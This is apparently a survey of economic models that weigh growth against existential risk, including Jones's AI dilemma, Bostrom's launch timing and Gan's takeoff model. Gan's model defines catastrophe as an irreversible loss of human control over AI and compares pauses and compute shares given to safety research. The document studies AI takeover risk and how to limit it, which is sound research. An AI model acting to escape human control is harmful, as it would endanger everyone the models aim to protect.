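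A more practical objection is that the paper's planner sets policy on existential risk as if the whole world acted together. Carl Shulman raises this in a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online post about the paper. Aschenbrenner accepts that safety is a global public good, so each country has an incentive to leave the cost to others. He replies that institutions will probably aim for the optimum over the very long run, even if they fall short now. But on the simulated path, safety must start growing in importance within a few centuries. If the division of research between consumption and safety stayed fixed, the same acceleration would only add to the danger.

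### Technology as the source of danger

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that believing existential risk is high tends to weaken the case for working to reduce it, because a civilisation that survives this century will probably perish in a later one. *High risk, low reward* calculates that if the risk is 20 percent in every century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. This would change if we were living in a time of perils, because surviving the present danger would then lead to a long and safe future. Thorstad examines Aschenbrenner's model closely for this reason.

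In Aschenbrenner's formula, an unused idea is harmless. Thorstad objects that technology itself can be the danger. In the example from *Summary*, the risk of bioterrorism grows with the ability to make and distribute biological materials, even if ordinary people consume no more than before. If the hazard depended on the stock of ideas A instead of the goods C, moving workers out of the consumption industries would reduce risk only because they would make more safety goods. The planner would have to rely much more on directing what scientists study, and she could not undo a dangerous discovery.

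Thorstad gives asteroids as an example of a risk that more safety work may not reduce. Reducing that risk much further would require technology to deflect asteroids. Mining companies and armed forces would probably use the same technology, which could make an impact more likely. Such safety research adds to both consumption technology (A) and safety technology (B), which Aschenbrenner's equations keep separate.

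Thorstad requires the dangerous period to last less than fifty centuries and the risk afterwards to be below 1 percent a century. Given its assumptions, the simulation meets these conditions, because the hazard reaches that level about seventeen centuries from now if it keeps falling at its long-run rate after the simulation ends. The dispute is therefore about the hazard formula and the planner rather than how quickly the risk falls.

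Trammell and Aschenbrenner answered the objection in 2024 with their model in which technology itself raises the hazard. Their paper covers different choices from Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, although the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that published both, lists it as an update. The new model no longer assumes a growing population, but its technology is exogenous and it has no scientists to reassign, so it cannot be used to compare slowing research with redirecting it.

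### Slowing research or redirecting it

The table uses Aschenbrenner's equations, with his ε, β and λ = 0.3, to show the immediate effect of several changes in research. It assumes that both stocks of ideas grow at 1.8 percent a year and population at 1 percent, that 95 percent of scientists work on consumption and 5 percent on safety, and that the division of workers stays fixed.

| Change in research | Growth of consumption ideas per year | Growth of safety knowledge per year | Change in the hazard per year |
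|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% | +0.28% |
| Half as many scientists in both fields | 1.46% | 1.46% | +0.25% |
| No research at all | 0 | 0 | +0.10% |
| Half as many scientists in safety only | 1.8% | 1.46% | +0.38% |
| Half as many scientists in consumption only | 1.46% | 1.8% | +0.14% |
| Half the consumption scientists move to safety | 1.46% | 3.64% | −0.41% |

Halving all research barely changes the path of the hazard, because slower progress in safety offsets most of the benefit of fewer dangerous ideas. Moving half the consumption scientists into safety slows consumption growth by exactly as much as halving all research does, but the hazard starts to fall. The effect is so large partly because so few scientists work on safety to begin with that the move multiplies their number by more than ten.

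Because ideas get harder to find, both stocks eventually return to growing at 1.8 percent a year. The hazard then rises by 0.28 percent a year again, though from about a sixth of the level it would otherwise have reached. To keep the hazard falling, society has to keep moving scientists and workers from consumption to safety. On Aschenbrenner's optimal path, the share in the consumption sector falls in the long run by about 0.47 percent a year, halving roughly every 150 years. This shift both slows consumption growth and lowers the hazard.

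In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner limit their claim that acceleration reduces risk to "sector-neutral acceleration," which speeds up all technology alike.

A slowdown that cuts the same share of scientists everywhere may not be neutral. Jones gave both fields the same λ and φ to make his results easier to trace, and Aschenbrenner did the same because he saw no reason to expect a difference. But safety research may be harder to divide among many people. If λ were 0.6 for consumption research and 0.3 for safety research, halving both staffs would slow the growth of consumption ideas to 1.19 percent a year and of safety knowledge only to 1.46 percent. The hazard would then rise by 0.14 percent a year instead of 0.28 percent, and adding scientists to both fields would make it rise faster.

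The two kinds of research may also depend on each other. In the model, scientists can build up safety knowledge while consumption research makes no progress. In practice, engineers may be unable to design protection for a machine that nobody has built, and vaccine researchers use tools from other fields. The more safety research depends on other research, the less a society can gain by moving scientists from one to the other.

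## How much risk to accept for faster growth, and when to stop

In the simplest model of *Life and Growth*, society cannot redirect dangerous research and can only choose whether to stop it. Each generation decides whether to do a round of research, which usually makes everyone richer but carries a small, fixed chance of catastrophe. Jones compares this to Russian roulette. Once society stops doing research, it faces no further risk of catastrophe.

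### Why a rich society stops

Let c be consumption today, g the gain from one round of research and π the chance that the round ends in catastrophe. Another round is worthwhile if

(1 − π)·u(c(1 + g)) > u(c).

When g and π are small, this is approximately the condition

v(c) < g/π,

where v(c) is again the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is the same in every round. If γ is 1 or above, the left side rises as people grow richer, so at some level of consumption research is no longer worth the danger.

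Suppose each round raises consumption by 50 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. With γ = 2, society stops after four rounds, having become five times as rich and taken a total risk of 3.9 percent. With logarithmic utility, it continues for 85 rounds and takes a 57 percent risk to raise consumption more than 900 trillion-fold. With γ = 1/2 and ū at zero, a year of life is always worth two years' consumption, so society never stops and catastrophe is certain.

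In a 2010 draft, Jones let society choose its growth rate, with the risk of catastrophe in each generation proportional to growth. Growth and risk both taper off to zero if γ is 1 or above, but growth continues until catastrophe if γ is below 1. In his example with γ = 1/2, each generation is five times as rich as the last and faces a 33 percent chance of catastrophe.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

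Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The figures below come from the 2023 working paper, which preceded the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

While society runs the AI, consumption grows at a rate g and the hazard rate is δ. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times as high and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that consumption then stays constant for ever. One more year of AI adds g to consumption but puts at risk lives worth v(c). The planner therefore runs the AI until

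v(c) = g/δ.

Population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the US average over the past 150 years. He tries existential risks of 1 and 2 percent a year, figures he calls "completely made up." At 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, up from 6.

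| Curvature γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so for v(c) to reach 10, log c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 11/7. At a hazard of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on for any γ in the table.

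A safer AI can increase total risk because the planner chooses to run it for longer. With γ = 2, halving the hazard from 1 to 0.5 percent a year extends the running time from 4.5 to 11 years and raises the total risk from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. If the hazard is only 0.1 percent a year, the total risk falls to 2.6 percent.

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble, since they gain more from extra consumption. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption, and would run the AI for a while even at a hazard of 2 percent. But below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, the formula implies that life is worse than death, which is plainly wrong for the large part of the world's population that lives on less than that.

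### A single gamble

Jones's richer model lets consumption grow over time and adds births and ordinary deaths. Society now decides once, between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries an immediate, one-off chance that everyone dies. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year for ever with no existential risk at all. The planner adopts the AI if the chance of extinction is below a cut-off

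p* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if nobody dies).

Jones assumes a mortality rate of 1 percent a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. With his other assumptions, this makes the effective discount rate 2 percent. He considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent and one that causes a singularity, meaning here that consumption immediately becomes infinite. Each may also halve ordinary mortality.

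| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when γ is above 1, because utility has a ceiling. If the AI does not change mortality, the cut-off for a singularity is

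p* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. With γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7, because people today already have six sevenths of the highest possible utility. The second factor is 1/2, because ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining gain anyway. The product is 7.1 percent. If γ is 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer a γ above 1.

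The ceiling on utility may rise as people invent new goods. Tom Houlden reports this objection, which he credits to Trammell, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online post that summarises and extends the paper. Someone with unlimited wealth today, for example, can buy medicines and devices that did not exist a thousand years ago. An AI that invented such goods quickly would be worth more risk than the table suggests.

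### Longer lives and future people

Halving mortality raises the cut-offs so much because the planner is then trading one risk of death for another, and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a constant level of yearly welfare worth a third more in total. A planner would accept up to a 25 percent chance of losing everything for that gain, even if consumption stayed the same.

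Concern for the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones lowers the discount rate so that, at present mortality, the effective rate is 0.55 percent. With γ = 2 and a singularity, the cut-off then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if the AI leaves mortality unchanged, because ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway and a patient planner can wait. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does the cut-off.

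But if the AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. The effective discount rate is 0.05 percent with the AI and 0.55 percent without it, so a constant yearly welfare is worth eleven times as much with the AI. The planner would accept up to a ten-in-eleven chance of losing the future for that gain.

Much of this comes from how the planner counts people. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner adds up everyone's welfare. He also gives an example with a constant number of births each year, in which doubling the length of life doubles the population. A planner who adds up welfare without discounting would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange for that doubling. A planner who looked only at average welfare at each date would see no benefit in the larger population.

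Houlden shows that a planner who adds up everyone's welfare accepts more risk if the AI also makes the population grow. With population growth at a rate n, the planner in the simple model runs the AI until v(c) = g/(δ − n). She considers a hazard of 2 percent with population growth of 1 percent no worse than a hazard of 1 percent with a constant population. If n is at least as high as δ, she always prefers to run the AI for another year, even though the chance that anyone survives shrinks towards zero.

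Jones points out another ethical assumption, which is that his planner considers a 10 percent chance of human extinction no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and in their view every cut-off in the table is too high.

### Ordinary growth and the option to wait

In Jones's simple model, growth ends when the AI does. Houlden lets consumption keep growing at 2 percent a year while the AI is off, and spreads the risk over time. With logarithmic utility, working his set-up through gives the stopping rule

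v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

Only the growth that the AI adds, g − g₀, now counts as its benefit. The last term appears because a catastrophe would also destroy future ordinary growth. With AI growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, Houlden finds that the running time under nearly logarithmic utility falls from 37 years to 15. The formula gives 15 years at a discount rate of 4 percent and zero at a discount rate of 1 percent. With γ = 2, the planner does not switch this AI on at either discount rate. If AI growth is 30 percent instead, ordinary growth matters much less.

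Houlden also distinguishes the rate at which people discount their own later years from the rate at which a government discounts the welfare of later generations. When he lowers only the government's rate, welfare without AI rises by more than welfare with a singularity, because later generations will be richer than the present one if ordinary growth continues, whereas after a singularity everyone is equally rich.

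His planner can also delay the AI while researchers make it safer. In his calculations, a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard by 5 or 10 percent changes the value of the future by about −0.4 to +3.3 percent, and it helps only when utility has little curvature. When the planner could choose the length of the pause, his original table showed no pause in most cases. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had produced local instead of global optima, and that with corrected code pausing was optimal in more cases.

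The set-up does favour waiting when utility is more curved. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent, AI growth of 30 percent and a hazard that starts at 1 percent a year and falls at 20 percent a year during the pause, the best pause is about eleven years. The planner then runs the AI for about nine years at a hazard of 0.11 percent a year, for a total risk of about 1 percent. Without a pause, she would run it for two and a half years and accept a total risk of 2.4 percent. The 20 percent rate is an assumption, and Houlden stresses that waiting achieves nothing unless somebody uses the time for safety work.

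### When AI is better not built

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without it, consumption grows at 1.75 percent a year and AI poses no existential risk, while growth might reach 30 percent if it is developed. The table shows the greatest danger their planner would accept for 30 percent growth at a discount rate of 3 percent, taking each kind of danger separately.

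| Curvature γ | Immediate one-off risk | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction | Highest acceptable ceiling on the yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty | 20 years | 8.9% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

The columns are closely related when γ is above 1. With γ = 1.5, the planner will give up at most 0.28 percent of discounted welfare for faster growth. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the years after year 196 also account for 0.28 percent of total discounted welfare.

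The last column comes from a hazard that rises with consumption, C, towards a fixed ceiling:

δ = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C−1))).

Here m̄ is the ceiling, and ζ determines how quickly the hazard approaches it. (This ζ has nothing to do with the speed exponent.) In another version the hazard has no ceiling and rises with the logarithm of consumption:

δ = ε·log C.

If consumption grows at a steady rate, this hazard rises by the same amount every year, so catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ at 1.5 or 2, the planner builds the AI only if ε is too small for the numerical method to distinguish from zero. With logarithmic utility, she accepts an ε of up to about 0.0009. At that level, humanity survives for about fifty years on average under the model's assumptions, and she prefers those years of explosive growth to an endless future with 1.75 percent growth.

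The extreme caution at higher γ depends heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life is worth no more than death. Their tables imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth around 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's papers, and people are so close to the ceiling on utility that growth can add almost nothing. With Jones's value of life, the acceptable one-off risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent for γ = 1.5, and from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent for γ = 2. The conclusion that society should build transformative AI only if it is almost completely safe therefore depends on the high value of life as well as on a γ above 1.

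Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk, but their figures show this only when utility has no ceiling. With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 percent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 88 percent. With γ = 1.5, which gives utility a ceiling, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. As in Jones's model, this is because slow growth also brings utility close to the ceiling eventually.

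They add that the people who make the decision, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be more willing to take risks than the public. A γ of 1 or below might then describe the decisions they make better than it describes what most people want.

### Paying to make AI safer

Even if society is certain to build advanced AI, it can choose how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American government agencies place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

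Willingness to pay is only part of the answer, because spending may not work. In the model, extinction can happen once, at the end of a ten-year period. If society spends a share x of GDP on safety each year until then, the probability of extinction is

p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αx).

Here p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent, φ is a half, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The curvature γ is 2, and the planner gives no weight to future generations.

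The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. In the formula, ten years of such spending would lower the risk of extinction from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. If p₀ is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent. According to *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the paper, the best share is 5.9 percent if safety measures can reduce the risk by only a fifth, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of later generations. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best policy in the model is to spend nothing once p₀ is below about 0.24 percent.

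Jones also draws the main parameters at random, and the resulting spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP. He lets the share of removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99 percent, so on average the spending works well. Nobody has measured this share, and the average would be lower if safety money proved hard to spend usefully. His more modest claim, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile in most cases, would be more likely to hold in that situation. In a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) suggested taxing AI chips to subsidise safety, because AI companies do not bear the full risk they create. He described spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or $100 billion, as easy to justify.

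With logarithmic utility and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up far more, 87.5 percent of consumption in every future year, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at that growth rate, consumption would return to its original level in seven years.

### Is it safe to stop?

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, stopping permanently eventually leads to existential catastrophe because every level of technology carries some hazard. In Jones's models, the hazard falls to zero once research ends (the Russian roulette model) or the AI is turned off (*The A.I. Dilemma*), so the planner can stop safely at a finite level of technology.

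The models also differ over speed. Cumulative risk in Jones's simple AI model is

X = δT = (δ/g)·log(c*/c₀),

where c₀ is consumption at the start and c* is consumption at the stopping point. If running the AI more intensively raises growth and the yearly hazard in proportion, this is transition risk with a speed exponent of 1. Cumulative risk then depends on how far society goes, not on how fast it gets there. Four rounds of Russian roulette are likewise equally dangerous over four years or four centuries. With state risk alone, technology eventually reaches every level and only the speed can change.

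Adding a background hazard to Jones's model does not reconcile them. If nuclear weapons cause a hazard of 0.1 percent a year with or without AI, that hazard acts like a higher discount rate, and the discount rate drops out of the simple stopping rule. Permanent survival becomes impossible, but the planner still stops at the same point. The case for continuing requires AI to lower the background hazard.

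Suppose that adopting the AI would permanently remove the 0.1 percent hazard and bring no other benefit. The planner would then accept a one-off risk of up to 4.8 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, and up to 91 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in Jones's case of lower mortality. A planner who cared only about permanent survival would accept any risk short of certainty, because catastrophe would eventually be certain without the AI.

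Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI would reduce other existential risks enough to justify the risk it adds. They put humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at hundreds of thousands of years or more, and think nuclear and biological weapons might shorten it by a factor of ten or a hundred. They expect AI without guaranteed safety to reduce it to decades. AI could also raise the background hazard, for example by designing pathogens. But a hazard that seems small to a planner with ordinary discounting can still determine the choice of someone who cares about the next million years.

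Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument therefore holds only if the present level of technology is dangerous enough to matter and further progress will eventually make the hazard fall far enough. Jones's argument requires that stopping be possible, permanent and harmless. This is more plausible for an AI that nobody has built than for nuclear missiles, which remain dangerous even if all weapons research ends. It is also doubtful for an AI that has already run for years, because copies of the system and the knowledge it produced might remain after it is switched off.

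The more we care about future people, the more the choice of premises matters, though this concern doesn't settle which premises are right. If stopping is safe and ordinary growth can continue, a very patient planner with a γ above 1 should refuse almost any gamble on faster growth. But if stopping leaves a permanent hazard that only new technology can remove, the same planner should accept a much riskier gamble than an impatient planner would.

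## Slowing AI to gain time for safety research

A delay can make civilisation safer if researchers use the time to make the next technology less dangerous. The growth models mostly leave out this benefit. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main models, for example, time alone brings no protection. Existing dangers also continue during a delay, so a delay lowers total risk only if safety research removes risk faster than waiting adds it.

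### When waiting lowers risk

Suppose developers can launch a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, either now or later. The launch carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, which safety research gradually lowers. Let X be the cumulative risk from the launch, m the rate at which safety research lowers it, and w the hazard rate while the developers wait. Over a short time dt, waiting removes mX dt of risk and adds w dt, so it lowers total risk as long as

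mX > w.

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe at launch means that X is 0.105. If research lowers X by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes about ten times as much risk as it adds. Each further year removes less, and after about 24 years, waiting longer would add more risk than it removes. Launching at that point brings the total chance of catastrophe, including the risk during the wait, to 3.3 percent, compared with 10 percent for launching immediately.

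As Bostrom explains in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in a 2021 model by Damon Binder the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same as the condition that mX equals the background hazard, because the chance of a successful launch is e^(−X), which grows at the proportional rate mX.

Slower safety research does not always justify a longer wait. Bostrom favours an early launch both when safety progress is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, and when it is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. The condition above gives the same pattern for a 10 percent launch risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year.

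| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Launch risk after the wait | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 2% | 37 years | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 24 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 8 years | 0.2% | 1.0% |

Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside, so ordinary deaths during a delay count against waiting. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching at once would therefore raise life expectancy even at a 97 percent risk of killing everyone.

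The option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, his assumptions about lifespans imply that launching is best for existing people once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, someone who wants only to avoid an existential catastrophe would wait until the launch risk reached about 1 percent. Both results use the same forecast of safety progress, so most of the difference comes from whose lives count.

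Bostrom also expects the rate of safety progress to change. Before anyone has built an AI capable of superintelligence, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, then a long slowdown. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best policy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deployment. It might even help to speed up the early stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

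### Dividing up computing power

Two proposals from 2026 would slow AI companies to gain time for safety. In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options, which Gan summarises. Governments could pause improvements to the most advanced models, reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research (70 and 25 percent in the group's example), make companies use nine-month-old models for AI research, or cap the existential risk from each company at, say, 1 percent a month. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could give safety work another year or two. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that month, covers monitoring and audits but, as Gan points out, sets aside no computing power for safety research.

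Gan models a takeoff, the period between the first AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company allocates 45 percent of it to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

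The hazard rate is

δ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ] · e^(−Z).

Here h(F) is the state hazard from having a model of capability F in use. Ḟ is how fast capability rises, and k(F) is the transition hazard per unit of capability gained, which Gan calls step hazard. Z is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards in the same proportion. Adding log 2 (about 0.69) to Z halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

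Half of the usual safety learning needs no computing power of its own, since a company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The rest grows with the square root of safety's share, s, so knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to

y(s) = 1/2 + 1/2 · √(s/0.05).

If a company puts all its computing power into safety research, the share rises twentyfold but learning becomes only 2.7 times as fast.

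### Why slowing down is not enough

Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so that Z stays at zero. Adding up the risk by level of capability, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do for technology, gives

X = ∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Slower progress raises the first term because the company spends longer with each model. It leaves the second unchanged because the speed exponent here is 1. If each term contributes 0.1 at normal speed, halving the speed raises cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.3. But if the company also uses the extra time to build enough safety knowledge to halve both hazards throughout, cumulative risk falls to 0.15.

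Slowing AI can also raise the risk in Gan's scenario. Cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of computing power stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. If safety research is useless, this cut raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay then comes near the end of the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous.

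Gan also compares the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, adjusting each rule to delay progress by a year. Minimum shares for customers and safety research lower the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. A pause in which capability researchers' computing power goes to safety lowers it by 21 to 68 points. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from a 12-point increase to a 36-point decrease. Whether a delay helps can therefore depend on how a company uses its computing power during the delay.

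### What a month of research is worth

The scenario's central numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgments. The group puts the length of a full-speed takeoff at 18 months and the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent. It expects the chance to fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, and calculates that a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to achieve it.

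The model assumes that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so it provides no evidence for that assumption. It can show what would follow if the assumption were right.

At full speed, the cumulative risk is 1.386. At the start of the takeoff, a one-month pause removes about 0.119 of this risk and adds only 0.002, because the first model is not very dangerous. Pausing becomes less worthwhile as more capable models come into use and less risk remains ahead. By month 15.9, a pause with the usual amount of safety research no longer lowers total risk. This is late in the takeoff but early in terms of danger, because three quarters of the full-speed risk comes in the last three months.

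The benefit depends heavily on how well safety research works. If a month of research removed only 1 percent of later hazard, and a takeoff at full speed still carried a 75 percent risk, a year's pause would lower the risk only to 71.5 percent under the same formula.

### Limiting both danger and delay

Gan tests whether a regulator could guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed a monthly limit and that a rival will not have time to overtake the leading company. The scenario limits the combined hazard from three companies to 0.0492 a month. It also lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months late, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

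Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. To reach the limit, safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The 18-month takeoff and the permitted year of delay give the company 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as in the scenario, the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

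Even this is optimistic, because a company that spends everything on safety never finishes developing the AI. Gan therefore works out a policy that includes both safety research and development. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path exactly a year late, using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent and leaving the other 87.5 percent for safety research.

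Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario. At exactly that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. A full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent risk, even at the scenario's higher productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. They receive nothing until month 30, but the loss is small because computing power keeps doubling, so most of the value comes in the later years.

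Other versions of the policy let customers keep more computing power but need more productive safety research.

| Policy | Productivity needed (scenario = 1) | Risk left at the scenario's productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 1 | 8% | about half | 4.1% |
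| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

The figures for lost services do not account for the risk that customers die in the takeoff. Customers have only a 25 percent chance of surviving a full-speed takeoff, so they can expect far more services in total under any of these policies.

An 8 percent risk is still high. In Jones's single-gamble model with γ = 2, the planner would not accept it for 10 percent growth alone. The monthly limit does not guarantee low risk either, since a hazard that stayed at the limit for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Total risk under the policies is much lower because the hazard comes close to the limit only towards the end.

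A lower estimate of AI risk would not make the promises easier to keep in this exercise. Gan cites a forecasting group that gives a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Starting from these figures lowers every hazard, but Gan lowers the monthly limit in proportion, so the same number of halvings is needed. If the limit stayed at its original level, fewer halvings would be needed.

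If the regulator overestimates how productive safety research is, it can't both limit the danger and keep development on schedule as promised. A rule that slows development just enough to stay within the monthly limit causes a 12-month delay in the scenario, but 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Rules that fix the shares of computing power keep development on schedule but leave the extra danger unaddressed. All of this assumes that assessors can measure the hazard, which nobody can do at present.

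### Pausing early or late

Gan usually finds that safety research should come at the start, whereas Bostrom favours a pause near the end. The next table compares 12-month pauses in which computing power moves from capability research to safety research, under different assumptions about how much the productivity of safety research grows during the takeoff and what share of early safety knowledge still works for the final model.

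| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that remains useful | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A late start has a noticeable advantage only if more capable models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. Even then, waiting nine months lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

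The two economic accounts also differ in what is dangerous during a pause. In Gan's model, the company keeps using its best model, so a late pause leaves a very dangerous system in use. In Bostrom's, developers have finished the system but not yet deployed it, and the main harm from waiting is that people continue to die of other causes. A late pause in his account therefore depends on being able to study a superintelligent system without letting it cause harm.

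During a pause, chips keep improving and companies keep building data centres, so developers have more computing power when they resume. Bostrom warns that this could lead to explosive advances that are riskier than steady progress. But in Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything about safety. Waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative risk, while faster progress through the later, more dangerous levels removes 0.201. If the pause starts after month 12.8, waiting adds more risk than the faster progress removes.

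In this example, a pause works because it leads to an acceleration, which shortens exposure to state risk. If the speed exponent were above 1, the acceleration would also increase transition risk, and Bostrom's warning could be right.

Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later. Research might move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. A temporary pause could become permanent by default. Neither his timing calculations nor Gan's include these political effects.

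### Taking computing power from customers instead

A company can do more safety research without slowing its capability research if it takes the computing power from serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares this with taking the computing power from capability research. The paper uses the same equations and most of the same scenario, so it is not independent evidence.

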